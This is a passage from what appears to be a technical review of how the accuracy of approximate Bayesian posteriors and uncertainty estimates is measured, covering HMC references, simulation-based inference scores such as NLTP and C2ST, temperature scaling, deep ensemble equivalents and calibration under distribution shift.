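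The table also shows that predictive performance is a good guide to closeness to the reference on clean images but a poor one on corrupted images. On clean images, the seven methods that need less computation than HMC rank in the same order by accuracy as by agreement (a rank correlation of 1). On corrupted images, the rank correlation is only 0.18. Some of the match on clean images is automatic, because two classifiers that are both usually right must usually agree. The three distances also help to explain the change. HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on clean images, so methods that predicted better tended to be closer to it. On corrupted images, HMC predicted worse than all the others, and a method could predict better by moving away from it.

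### How far the reference can be trusted

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls these runs a gold-standard reference, but unlike a formula, they aren't guaranteed to give the correct answer. Izmailov and colleagues point out that HMC could miss regions containing most of the posterior's probability, and that no check can rule this out. They compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The chains showed little sign of having explored different regions for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, though they clearly had for some of the weights.

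The HMC row gives an idea of the remaining error. One chain differs from the other two by a total variation of 0.074, about three-quarters of the distance between HMC and the best method that needs less compute. Part of this difference is sampling noise, because each chain contributes only 240 networks. The result for mean-field variational inference probably holds, but the differences between the methods at 0.109, 0.110 and 0.111 are too small to rank them reliably.

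Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, strongly favour sampling but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks on a realistic computing budget. They also distrust the usual convergence checks. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its predictions, so chains can differ in their weights for harmless reasons. Checks on predictions avoid this problem, but Sommer and Rügamer warn that these checks can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike.

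Much of their own evidence for sampling consists of predictive scores. For example, they report a log predictive density of −0.26 for a sampler on CIFAR-10, compared with −0.30 for a deep ensemble. The higher score is a good reason to use the sampler for prediction, but it does not show that the sampler is closer to the exact posterior than the ensemble is.

*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) compares a fast method with a reference made up of four chains of a million draws each. On tasks where the chains' own error could be measured, their error in the posterior mean was 0.00063, compared with 0.047 for the fast method's direct prediction, so the reference was easily accurate enough for the comparison.

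*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how far an approximate posterior is from the exact one without a reference chain. Variational methods maximise a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to the training data, and the gap between the two equals the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one. The log probability is usually too hard to compute, but the researchers made it feasible to estimate by drawing the data from the network's own prior, which also ensured that the model was correct.

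Such checks are difficult to extend to large models. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) proposed estimating epistemic uncertainty in language models from how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in the weights. They tested this against HMC on small synthetic problems and found rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.99. HMC was feasible only up to about a million parameters, so for networks of up to 100 million they used mean-field variational inference as the reference, and the rank correlation stayed above 0.96. This is weaker evidence, since Izmailov and colleagues found that mean-field inference was the furthest from HMC of all the approximate Bayesian methods they tested. The language models had billions of parameters, more than either reference covered.

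Ranking methods by closeness to HMC can also give a different order from ranking them by closeness to the truth. *SCOPE Before You Sample* (2026) measures both in simulations. In one, the paper's own method had a KL divergence from the truth of 0.210, slightly better than the 0.231 for full HMC. In *Laplace Bayesian transport maps for generative modeling of non-Gaussian climate fields*, Johnson, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2026) also judged an approximation by both its posterior and its predictions, in a model with only six hyperparameters. They report that a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak, accurately captured most summaries of the posterior with a fraction of the computation needed for sampling, and predicted well.

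### When prediction is the goal

One reply is that most users want good predictions and care about the exact posterior only as a means to them. Deshpande and colleagues largely accept this. The usual arguments for basing decisions on the exact posterior assume that the model is correct. If it isn't, an approximation that predicts better may be more useful. They object to using test log-likelihood as evidence about the posterior when the analyst wants the posterior itself, for example to learn whether an input is related to the outcome.

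McLatchie and colleagues take the reply further and replace the Bayesian posterior with one designed for prediction. Both posteriors are distributions Q over the parameters that balance fit to the data against closeness to the prior. They differ in how they measure the fit:

Bayesian posterior: minimise −Σ (average over Q of log p(xᵢ | θ)) + KL(Q‖prior)

Predictively oriented posterior: minimise −Σ log (average over Q of p(xᵢ | θ)) + KL(Q‖prior)

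The general version also lets the user change the weight on the data and choose a different scoring rule. The Bayesian formula scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores, so with enough data it favours the single best value. The predictively oriented formula can favour a mixture because it scores the average of the predictions.

Suppose a forecaster considers only a fair coin and a two-headed coin, but the actual coin lands heads 70% of the time. After the first tail, the Bayesian posterior puts all its weight on the fair coin, and its predictions have a log-likelihood of −0.693 per toss. With enough data, the predictively oriented posterior puts about 40% of its weight on the two-headed coin and 60% on the fair one. This gives heads a probability of 0.7 and an average log-likelihood of −0.611 per toss, the best possible.

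McLatchie and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their posterior has a better expected score than the Bayesian one whenever a mixture of parameter values predicts better than any single value. If the model is correct, the difference between the two posteriors shrinks towards zero. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, both were used to predict redshift, a measure of how much light has stretched on its way to Earth. The new posterior had a better held-out log-likelihood and more accurate predictive intervals. The method is still hard to use for large networks because the current algorithm requires heavy computation and careful tuning.

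The predictions improve, but the weights no longer describe beliefs about a single true parameter. In the coin example, the forecaster gives the two-headed coin a weight of 40% even after seeing tails, which that coin can't produce. McLatchie and colleagues instead interpret the weights as the share of the data that each parameter value describes best. When they modelled 5,988 golf putts by distance, their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But each putt is a single success or failure, so a mixture of two curves gives the same predictions as one curve of a different shape, and both explanations get the same score.

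The change of meaning also affects joint predictions. Treating the 40% as the probability that one fixed coin has two heads gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 0.40, but the true probability is 0.028. On batches of ten tosses, this joint prediction scores 0.33 nats worse on average than the Bayesian one, even though the forecaster's marginal predictions are perfect. To get the joint prediction right, the forecaster has to treat every toss as a new random choice between the two coins.

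## Posteriors scored by one true value per case

Test log-likelihood is an unreliable measure of posterior accuracy because it scores predictions of new outcomes instead of the posterior itself. If researchers know the true parameters, they can score the posterior directly as a forecast of those parameters. In simulation-based inference, they can generate as many cases with known parameters as their computing resources allow.

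Scientists use simulation-based inference when their theory takes the form of a computer simulation. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain it with a thrown ball. The simulator takes the angle of the throw, adds random wind and measurement error, and returns the distance. The goal is to find the posterior over angles given a measured distance. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of that distance at each angle. For many realistic simulators, nobody can calculate this probability, because thousands of hidden random quantities may affect the result. In neural posterior estimation, researchers instead draw many angles from the prior, simulate a throw at each, and train a network to convert a distance into a distribution over angles. The trained network gives an approximate posterior for any new distance without further simulation.

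### Parameters as held-out outcomes

Researchers can test the network on fresh cases. For each one, they draw a parameter θ from the prior, simulate data x from it, and look up the density that the approximate posterior q gives to θ. The negative log probability of the true parameters (NLTP) is the average log-loss over N cases:

NLTP = −(1/N) × [log q(θ₁ | x₁) + log q(θ₂ | x₂) + … + log q(θₙ | xₙ)]

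Lower is better. The network's training minimises the same quantity on the training simulations.

Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, show what this average converges to. The probability of a pair (θ, x) factorises in two ways:

p(θ) p(x | θ) = p(x) p(θ | x)

Drawing a parameter and then simulating data from it therefore produces the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then a parameter from the exact posterior for those data. Each true parameter is thus a single draw from the exact posterior of its own case, even though nobody can write that posterior down. The KL identity applies within each case, with the exact posterior as the truth, and averaging over cases gives

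expected NLTP = average of KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)) + average of H(p(θ | x))

The entropy term is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest expected NLTP is closest to the exact posterior on average. Because the simulated data come from the model itself, an inflated posterior can't score best in the long run, as it could on test log-likelihood when a regression model was misspecified.

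### Why one case is not enough

The result holds only on average over cases. In the ball example, a distance of 13 metres can come from a low throw or a high one, but not from one in between. Suppose both ranges of angles are equally probable, and an approximate posterior covers only the low range, with the right shape. If the throw was low, this posterior gives the true angle twice the density that the exact posterior does, and scores 0.69 nats better. Only a case with a high throw would reveal the error. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the same point about posteriors with several peaks, and adds that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value.

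Lueckmann and colleagues give a Gaussian example, which they credit to Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The parameter has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the simulator adds noise with variance 1. In one case the true parameter is 0, but the noise produces an observation of 2.1. The exact posterior then has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Compare it with an approximation that has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1:

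| | Exact posterior | Approximation, too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Log density of the true parameter in this case | −1.675 | −1.470 |
| Average log density over all cases | −1.072 | −1.169 |

The approximation scores higher than the exact posterior in about 24% of single cases, 18% of batches of ten, and fewer than 1% of batches of 100.

### The classifier two-sample test

Lueckmann and colleagues compared eight algorithms on ten tasks, with ten observations per task, and decided not to rank them by NLTP. They considered ten observations too few for a reliable average. Using hundreds would have taken too much computation, because all but one of the algorithms must repeat inference for every new observation. Some algorithms also return only posterior samples, without a density to evaluate.

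They used the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) instead, which requires samples from a reference posterior. They trained a small neural network to distinguish 10,000 reference samples from 10,000 samples of the approximate posterior, and used its accuracy on held-out samples as the score. The best score is 0.5, which means the classifier does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it separates the two sets completely. Because the best score is known, they could conclude that no algorithm solved some of the tasks, even with 100,000 simulations. NLTP alone could not support that conclusion, because its best value depends on the unknown entropy.

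The need for reference samples limited the tasks to those with a computable likelihood. Some have an exact formula for the posterior. For others, the researchers designed their own sampling schemes, because standard Markov chain methods struggled with posteriors that have several peaks. As a check, they generated the reference samples twice, and a classifier could not tell the two sets apart.

The paper does not rank the algorithms by NLTP, but it reports how NLTP correlated with C2ST. The correlation was only 0.3 on the Two Moons task, whose posterior consists of two crescents, and 0.6 on the SLCP task, whose posterior has four peaks. Lueckmann and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to the small number of observations, so these figures are weak evidence of how NLTP would perform with hundreds of cases.

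Even with unlimited cases, the two measures could disagree. The best possible C2ST classifier has an accuracy of ½ plus half the total variation distance between the two posteriors. Suppose an approximation is right except that it gives no density to a region with 1% of the exact posterior's probability. The best classifier's accuracy is then 0.505, but the expected NLTP is infinite because the true parameter falls in that region in 1% of cases. The Gaussian approximation that was too wide has a finite NLTP and a C2ST accuracy of 0.583, so it ranks first by NLTP but second by C2ST.

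Even with a reference posterior, the ranking of methods can depend on how their samples are compared with it. Lueckmann and colleagues tested maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between sets of samples that depends on a chosen length scale. On one Two Moons observation, with the usual length scale, rejection sampling, which keeps the parameters whose simulated data fall closest to the observation, scored slightly better than a neural method (0.00729 against 0.00772, where lower is better). Yet the classifier could tell the rejection samples from the reference samples with an accuracy of 0.794, while its accuracy on the neural method's samples was near chance, at 0.502. With a shorter length scale, the distance agreed with the classifier.

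C2ST can detect differences that are invisible in the marginals. In *Simulation-based inference benchmark for weak lensing cosmology*, Zeghal, Lanzieri and colleagues (2024) inferred six properties of the universe from simulated maps of how matter bends light. They compared a neural method with 160,000 reference samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The marginals matched, but the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.6, which implies a total variation of at least 0.2. The researchers accepted 0.6 as their threshold for success because they cared mostly about the marginals. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the C2ST result doesn't show which of the two joint posteriors was more accurate.

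### Both measures in one study

Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Multifidelity Simulation-Based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators*, trained a network on a simplified simulator that takes little compute, then fine-tuned it on a small number of runs of one that takes much more. They compared this method with neural posterior estimation trained only on the second simulator, using C2ST where they had a reference posterior and NLTP where they did not.

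On three benchmark tasks, reference samples could be generated from the likelihood, and the methods were scored by the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) on 10 or 30 observations. Pretraining improved the scores, especially with at most 1,000 computationally demanding simulations.

No likelihood was available for two models from neuroscience, so the researchers switched to NLTP and used many more cases. The first model simulates a single neuron in detail. They scored the networks on 1,000 simulated cases, but used only 100 for variants that focus on a single observation, because those need retraining for each case. The second model simulates a network of 5,120 neurons whose connections change according to 24 unknown parameters. They used 10,000 cases for this model, even though a single run takes about five minutes. Pretraining improved NLTP on both models.

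The study applied the two measures to different tasks, so it doesn't test whether C2ST and NLTP would rank the same methods in the same order. For the large network, where the goal was to find parameters that produce realistic firing rates, the study also measured the share of posterior samples that did so. Pretraining raised this share by almost 30%. This supports the NLTP result, although a posterior concentrated on a few good parameter values could also score well.

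### A local test without reference samples

NLTP averages over all observations the simulator might produce, but a scientist often has only one. *Posterior SBC* (2025) points out that the same algorithm can work well for one posterior and have difficulty with another. A good average could therefore hide a bad posterior for the scientist's observation.

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, adapted the classifier test to single observations without requiring reference samples. For each simulated pair of a true parameter and its data, they draw another parameter from the approximate posterior for the same data. They then train a classifier to distinguish true parameters from approximate ones, with the data as an additional input. The best possible classifier gives a parameter the following probability of being true:

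d(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / [p(θ | x) + q(θ | x)]

If the exact posterior has a density of 0.6 at some parameter value and the approximation has 0.2, then d is 0.75. d equals ½ everywhere only if the two posteriors match. To test one observation, the researchers draw samples from the approximate posterior and average (d − ½)². They also retrain the classifier on randomly shuffled labels to see how large this average can get by chance.

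Such a classifier could in principle also supply the constant missing from NLTP. The logarithm of d/(1 − d) equals log(p/q), so its average over true pairs is the expected KL divergence, without the entropy term. In practice, the classifier's accuracy would limit the accuracy of the estimate.

Linhart and colleagues compared their local test with a version of C2ST that had access to the true posterior. On Two Moons, the two tests gave similar results as more training data improved the approximation. On SLCP, the local test's statistic fell much faster than the one based on true samples, making the approximation look better than it was. The researchers suggest that the larger number of observed quantities made the classifier's task harder.

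They also examined a simulator of brain signals with four parameters. A standard calibration test, which checks each parameter separately, detected no problem with the approximate posterior. The local test detected errors that grew as one parameter moved away from zero towards the limits of its prior.

A value of d near ½ may mean that the approximation is accurate or that the classifier has learned too little. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) identifies this dependence on a near-optimal classifier as a weakness of the local test and proposes a version that is more robust to a weak classifier. NLTP needs no second model, so it avoids this problem and is a simpler way to rank methods that provide a density.

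### Information gain in virtual staining

The calibration test that found no problem in the brain simulator ranks each true parameter among samples from its approximate posterior. If the posteriors are exact, every rank is equally likely. Lueckmann and colleagues note that an approximation that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes. In the Gaussian example, the prior would pass, but its average log density is −1.419, 0.347 nats below the exact posterior's.

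In *A Proper Scoring Rule for Virtual Staining*, Tonks, Hood and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a score for real data. Drug researchers often stain cells with fluorescent dye to measure features such as the brightness of the nucleus. Virtual staining predicts the fluorescent image from an ordinary microscope image. A generative model can produce many possible stained images of a cell, and measuring a feature in each gives a predictive distribution for that feature. The real stained image provides only one true value of each feature per cell.

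Researchers had usually pooled the predicted values over all cells and compared them with the pooled true values. This tests the marginal distribution of the feature over the dataset, but not whether the model assigns the right values to the right cells. Suppose half the cells are bright and half are dim, and the microscope image determines which. A model that gives the wrong answer 90% probability for every cell still gets the overall proportions exactly right.

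Tonks and colleagues therefore subtract the log-likelihood of a reference model that predicts the marginal distribution for every cell:

information gain = average log q(feature | image) − average log p(feature)

In the example, the wrong model has an information gain of log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.61 nats. A model that gives 90% to the right answer has the same marginal distribution but an information gain of 0.59 nats.

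Subtracting the reference cancels the effect of measurement units and gives zero the same meaning for every feature and dataset, which is why Tonks and colleagues consider the scores comparable across both. However, the expected information gain equals the mutual information between image and feature minus the model's average KL divergence from the truth, so the best attainable score depends on how much the image reveals about the feature. A small positive score could come from a poor model or an uninformative image, but a clearly negative score means that the model's predictions are further from the truth than the marginal distribution is.

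The researchers compared Pix2pixHD, which is a generative adversarial network, with a diffusion model on a dataset of 30,000 images. They drew 1,000 virtual stains per image from each model and measured 18 features. On one brightness feature, Pix2pixHD matched the marginal distribution slightly better, and judging by the ranks, the two models seemed about equally good. But the diffusion model's average log-likelihood was 10.54 nats higher. Pix2pixHD produced realistic values but assigned them to the wrong cells, and many true values lay far outside its predictions.

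The diffusion model had the higher information gain on every feature, although neither the marginals nor the ranks clearly favoured one model. Pix2pixHD's information gain was especially low on four brightness features. Uninformative images can't explain this, since the diffusion model had no such trouble with the same images. None of Pix2pixHD's scores was above zero, and only five of the diffusion model's were. For most features, then, both models predicted worse than the marginal distribution, even though the diffusion model's images looked realistic.

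The size of the 10.54-nat gap is less certain than its direction. The models produce samples, so the researchers had to fit a density to them, and the density far from the samples depends heavily on the type of curve they fitted. Pix2pixHD also relied on dropout to vary its images, and a different source of variation might have given it wider predictions and a better score.

### Observations from outside the simulator

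Tonks and colleagues scored their models on real cells, but in simulation-based inference the true parameters are known only for simulated data. The guarantee behind NLTP therefore holds only for data generated by drawing parameters from the prior and running the simulator. Deistler and colleagues warn that the results can be badly wrong if no parameter setting makes the simulations resemble the real observations. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) makes a similar point about calibration tests, which can't detect a misspecified simulator because they never use the real observation.

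A wrong simulator can reverse a ranking. In the Gaussian example, suppose the real instrument adds 1 to every measurement and the simulator leaves this out. On simulated data, the exact posterior beats the overly wide approximation by 0.097 nats. On real data, the exact posterior's average log density would be −1.322 and the approximation's would be −1.294, because the approximation's extra width partly makes up for the offset. Researchers could not observe this reversal, because they don't know the true parameters behind real measurements.

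Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, propose a check that needs no true parameters. They train several networks in the same way and compute the KL divergences between their posteriors for the real observation. Large divergences can indicate that the observation is unlike the training simulations, although insufficient training can also cause them. The check would probably miss the instrument's offset, because adding 1 to a measurement usually gives a value that the simulator often produces. The networks would have trained on many such values, so they would all give the same wrong posterior.

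## Image classifiers measured against deep ensembles

Nobody knows the true label probabilities for a collection of photographs, and no simulator can supply them. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compared image classifiers with a strong reference model, the deep ensemble. They first corrected for differences in overall confidence, which can change the ranking, and then converted each method's held-out log-likelihood into the number of networks a deep ensemble needs to match it.

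### Temperature scaling

A classification network computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Predictions become less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

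The usual way to choose the temperature T is to maximise the log-likelihood on a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). The log-loss is convex in 1/T, so the best T is easy to find. At that T, the average log-loss on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the model's predictions.

Suppose two classifiers distinguish cats from dogs. Classifier A is right 90% of the time but always gives its first choice a probability of 0.99. Classifier B is right 85% of the time and always gives its first choice 0.85. A's average log-likelihood is −0.470 nats and B's is −0.423, so B ranks first despite making more mistakes. Dividing A's logits by a temperature of about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 0.90 and raises its log-likelihood to −0.325. B is already at its best temperature, so A ranks first after tuning. Ashukha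 and colleagues conclude that comparing log-likelihoods at untuned temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking.

Ashukha and colleagues' clearest example is test-time augmentation on ImageNet. Each network in an ensemble receives a differently cropped and sometimes mirrored copy of the image, and the ensemble averages the predictions. With ResNet-50 networks, augmentation improved accuracy but lowered the log-likelihood of deep ensembles, so it looked harmful. After temperature scaling, it raised the log-likelihood of 50 networks from −0.788 to −0.739, and of ten networks from −0.805 to −0.793. With only five networks, augmentation lowered the log-likelihood from −0.823 to −0.855 even after scaling. They trace the augmented ensembles' poor calibration to the extreme random crops that are conventional for ImageNet, and found that milder crops avoided it.

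Scaling also changed rankings on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation lost most of their advantage over a single network for three of four architectures. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place for two architectures.

### Calibrated log-likelihood

Ashukha and colleagues call the log-likelihood at the best temperature T the calibrated log-likelihood. Estimating it requires labelled data to choose T, but the standard image datasets have only a training set and a test set. If examples were taken from the training set, the models could not be compared with others trained on all of it. Splitting the test set once avoids this problem, but the result depends on the split.

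They use test-time cross-validation instead. They randomly divide the test set into halves, choose the temperature T on each half and score the model on the other. They do this for five random divisions and average the results. No image is scored at a temperature chosen using that image, and averaging reduces the noise from any one division.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha and colleagues define the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method from its calibrated log-likelihood:

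DEE = smallest n ≥ 1 at which a deep ensemble of n networks scores at least as well as the method

The deep-ensemble scale is based on 128 trained networks per architecture for each CIFAR dataset and 50 for ImageNet, with linear interpolation between whole numbers of networks.

A snapshot ensemble saves a network each time the learning rate completes a cycle within one long training run. With ten snapshots on ImageNet, its calibrated log-loss was 0.843. The published losses for deep ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 50 networks are 0.935, 0.823, 0.805 and 0.788. A straight line between one and five networks would give a DEE of 4.3, which is too high because the loss falls steeply at first. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) found in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* that calibrated log-loss closely follows a power law in the number of networks. The curve 0.780 + 0.155 × n^(−0.8) matches all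 four published losses to within about 0.001. It gives 0.844 for three networks and 0.831 for four, so a loss of 0.843 corresponds to a DEE of about 3.1, compared with the published value of 3.2.

The table shows the DEE with 50 samples on ImageNet and 100 on the CIFAR datasets, where the ranges cover different architectures. A sample is one network or one random version of a network, so using more samples takes more computation at prediction time.

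| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 17.2–100 | 6.2–26.8 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 4.1–10.5 | 12.2–28.2 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 2.9–5.8 | 4.7–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 2.0–4.6 | 3.6–6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 1.3–2.6 | 1.5–2.4 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.2–1.6 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | 1.1–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 | not tested |

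Many methods that average dozens of predictions do no better than a deep ensemble of a few independently trained networks. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical Langevin sampling do better than the other methods on the CIFAR datasets, probably because they move between distant solutions during training, while the others stay near one. Methods that save networks along a single training run need between a half and a fifth of the training of a deep ensemble of the same quality, but up to 25 times more computation for each prediction.

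The DEE scale is uneven. On the ImageNet curve, adding a second network improves the log-loss by about 0.066 nats, while going from 10 networks to 50 improves it by only 0.017. An error of 0.001 nats therefore shifts a DEE near 3 by less than 0.1, but a DEE near 50 by about 9. Every method that scores worse than a single network gets a DEE of 1, so the scale cannot rank these methods against each other.

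A DEE also depends on how well the reference networks were trained. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, a snapshot ensemble reached a DEE of 100 with about 70 samples. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the reference networks needed longer training, which would make the snapshot ensemble look better than it was.

### Uncertainty or accuracy

A high DEE means only that a method scores as well as a deep ensemble of many networks. Deep ensembles don't necessarily match the true distribution, although their predictions on clean images were fairly close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

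A high held-out log-likelihood may mostly mean that the method is accurate. Ashukha and colleagues report a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy, rising above 0.95 after calibration. In their ImageNet results with 50 samples, ranking the six methods by error rate gives the same order as ranking them by calibrated log-likelihood, except that the last two tie on error. A single network with 50 augmented copies of each image had the same log-loss as ten networks without augmentation, 0.805, and their error rates were close (21.1% and 20.9%).

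The cats and dogs example helps explain why calibration strengthens the correlation. A classifier that gives every image the same confidence has a calibrated log-likelihood that depends only on its accuracy. Temperature scaling removes excess confidence, which could otherwise give two equally accurate models different log-likelihoods. The remaining differences come from accuracy and from how well each model distinguishes easy images from hard ones.

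Recognising hard images can matter a lot. Suppose classifier C is right 90% of the time, like A, but has a confidence of 0.99 on half the images and 0.81 on the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. It scores −0.271, compared with −0.325 for A after scaling. A classifier with uniform confidence would need an accuracy of more than 92% to match C's score. If a hospital sends the less certain half of its images to a specialist, C makes errors on 1% of the rest and A on 10%. Calibrated log-likelihood rewards this ability, but does not show whether a method scored higher because of it or because of better accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues discuss a more specific measure, the accuracy of each model after the same share of its least confident predictions is rejected.

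Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles offer more than a larger network of similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly identical Brier scores. Both improved on one ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81. A DEE score could therefore be expressed as the width of a single network instead of the number of networks in an ensemble. This weakens the idea that a high DEE reflects a kind of uncertainty that only an ensemble can represent.

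Better accuracy may also explain likelihood gains outside image classification. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles assign about 20% more likelihood to test outcomes than a single network does on standard vision benchmarks, but less than 1% more in graph classification. It adds that even these gains may come entirely from better point predictions. A deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) would also be hard to interpret on the graph datasets, because the log-likelihoods of a single network and an ensemble of five differ by less than 0.01 nats.

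### Whether users can calibrate

Calibrating models before comparing them is reasonable if users will calibrate them too. Ashukha and colleagues treat the model and its temperature as one system, since there is little point in penalising an error that adjusting one number can remove. If a user deploys the model without temperature scaling, the error remains, so the relevant score is the log-likelihood before scaling.

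Users may also have much less labelled data than the benchmark provides. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if a classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. The first mistake after deployment would then have a log-likelihood of minus infinity. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, or adding a small penalty to the fit.

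The choice of calibration method can affect the ranking as much as the number of networks. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) calibrates an ensemble with two numbers instead of one. The first is a temperature applied to each network, and the second stretches or shrinks the differences between the networks' logits. The second number has little effect where the networks agree, so it mainly changes predictions about unfamiliar inputs. A single temperature cannot correct an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones. In tests on text classification, ensembles of five models calibrated this way had a better log-likelihood on most datasets than ensembles of 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. Saying that a method performs as well as five networks is therefore incomplete without saying how both were calibrated.

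*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated. Ensembles also need calibration. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the best temperature generally differs from 1, even for very large ensembles.

### When the images change

Users often apply a model to data unlike its training data, such as photographs from a new camera. Suppose classifier A, scaled to a confidence of 0.90, is right on only 60% of a set of blurred images. Its average log-likelihood on them is −0.984, which a new temperature T would raise to −0.673. Test-time cross-validation on these images would report −0.673 because it uses their labels to choose T, but users without those labels would get −0.984.

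Ovadia and colleagues found early evidence of this problem when they applied 16 kinds of distortion to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, each at five strengths. They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling on clean images kept this error low for mild distortions but not for strong ones. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under distortion, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. When the researchers scrambled some of the inputs to a model that predicts ad clicks, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores than no scaling.

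The ranking can also change when the test images are shifted. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score on strongly shifted images. Among hundreds of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, however, Abe and colleagues found that a model's log-likelihood on ordinary images largely predicted its log-likelihood on shifted ones, and ensembles did no better than this relationship implied. Expected calibration error, by contrast, showed little correlation between the two settings. Accuracy may account for much of the difference, since it contributes heavily to log-likelihood and tends to carry over to shifted data. If so, a ranking by calibrated log-likelihood is a better guide to which model will remain most accurate than to which will have the most reliable confidence estimates.

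A deep ensemble can be the best method tested under distribution shift and still be unreliable. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble beat a single network, dropout and a more compact ensemble on CIFAR-10. Its log-loss was 0.152 on clean images but 1.682 on the most strongly corrupted ones, where its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. A classifier with 57.5% accuracy would score about 1.616 if it always gave its first choice a probability of 0.575 and divided the rest equally among the other classes. The ensemble's overconfidence therefore outweighed any benefit from varying its confidence between images.

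Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, extended the evidence to real shifts, such as different hospital scanners and geographical regions. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that averaging three models improved calibration under shift. Scaling the average gave better calibration on familiar data, while scaling each model before averaging was better on shifted data. Ashukha and colleagues scaled the average, which suits the familiar data they studied but may not give the best ensemble for shifted data.

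Roschewitz and colleagues improved single models' calibration under shift by adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, but this often made calibration worse on familiar data and tended to harm ensembles. The best results came from ensembles of foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) fine-tuned for the task.

The DEE values from 2020 come from older convolutional networks, so they are poor guides to current models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer architectures, including vision transformers, kept their calibration better under distribution shift. In some fields, though, pretrained models are still poorly calibrated under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models on satellite images with simulated clouds. For models pretrained on Earth observation data, temperature scaling on clear images barely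 changed the average calibration error under moderate cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar data and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, under distribution shift. Temperature scaling on familiar data would make these models more confident, which could worsen their calibration under shift.

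## Epistemic uncertainty scores tested where the truth is known

Calibration concerns a model's total uncertainty about an outcome. Many methods also give each prediction a separate score for the epistemic part. A hospital could use this score to decide which scans to send to a specialist, who can help if the uncertainty comes from the model but perhaps not if the scan itself is ambiguous. A test label can't directly confirm the score, because it shows only one outcome, not how close the model's predicted probability was to the true one.

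### What a loss on outcomes rewards

Some networks are designed to report epistemic uncertainty directly. They output a distribution Q over possible class probabilities instead of a single probability per class. Q should be wide when the network has seen little relevant data and narrow when it has seen a lot. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether training on observed labels gives Q the right width.

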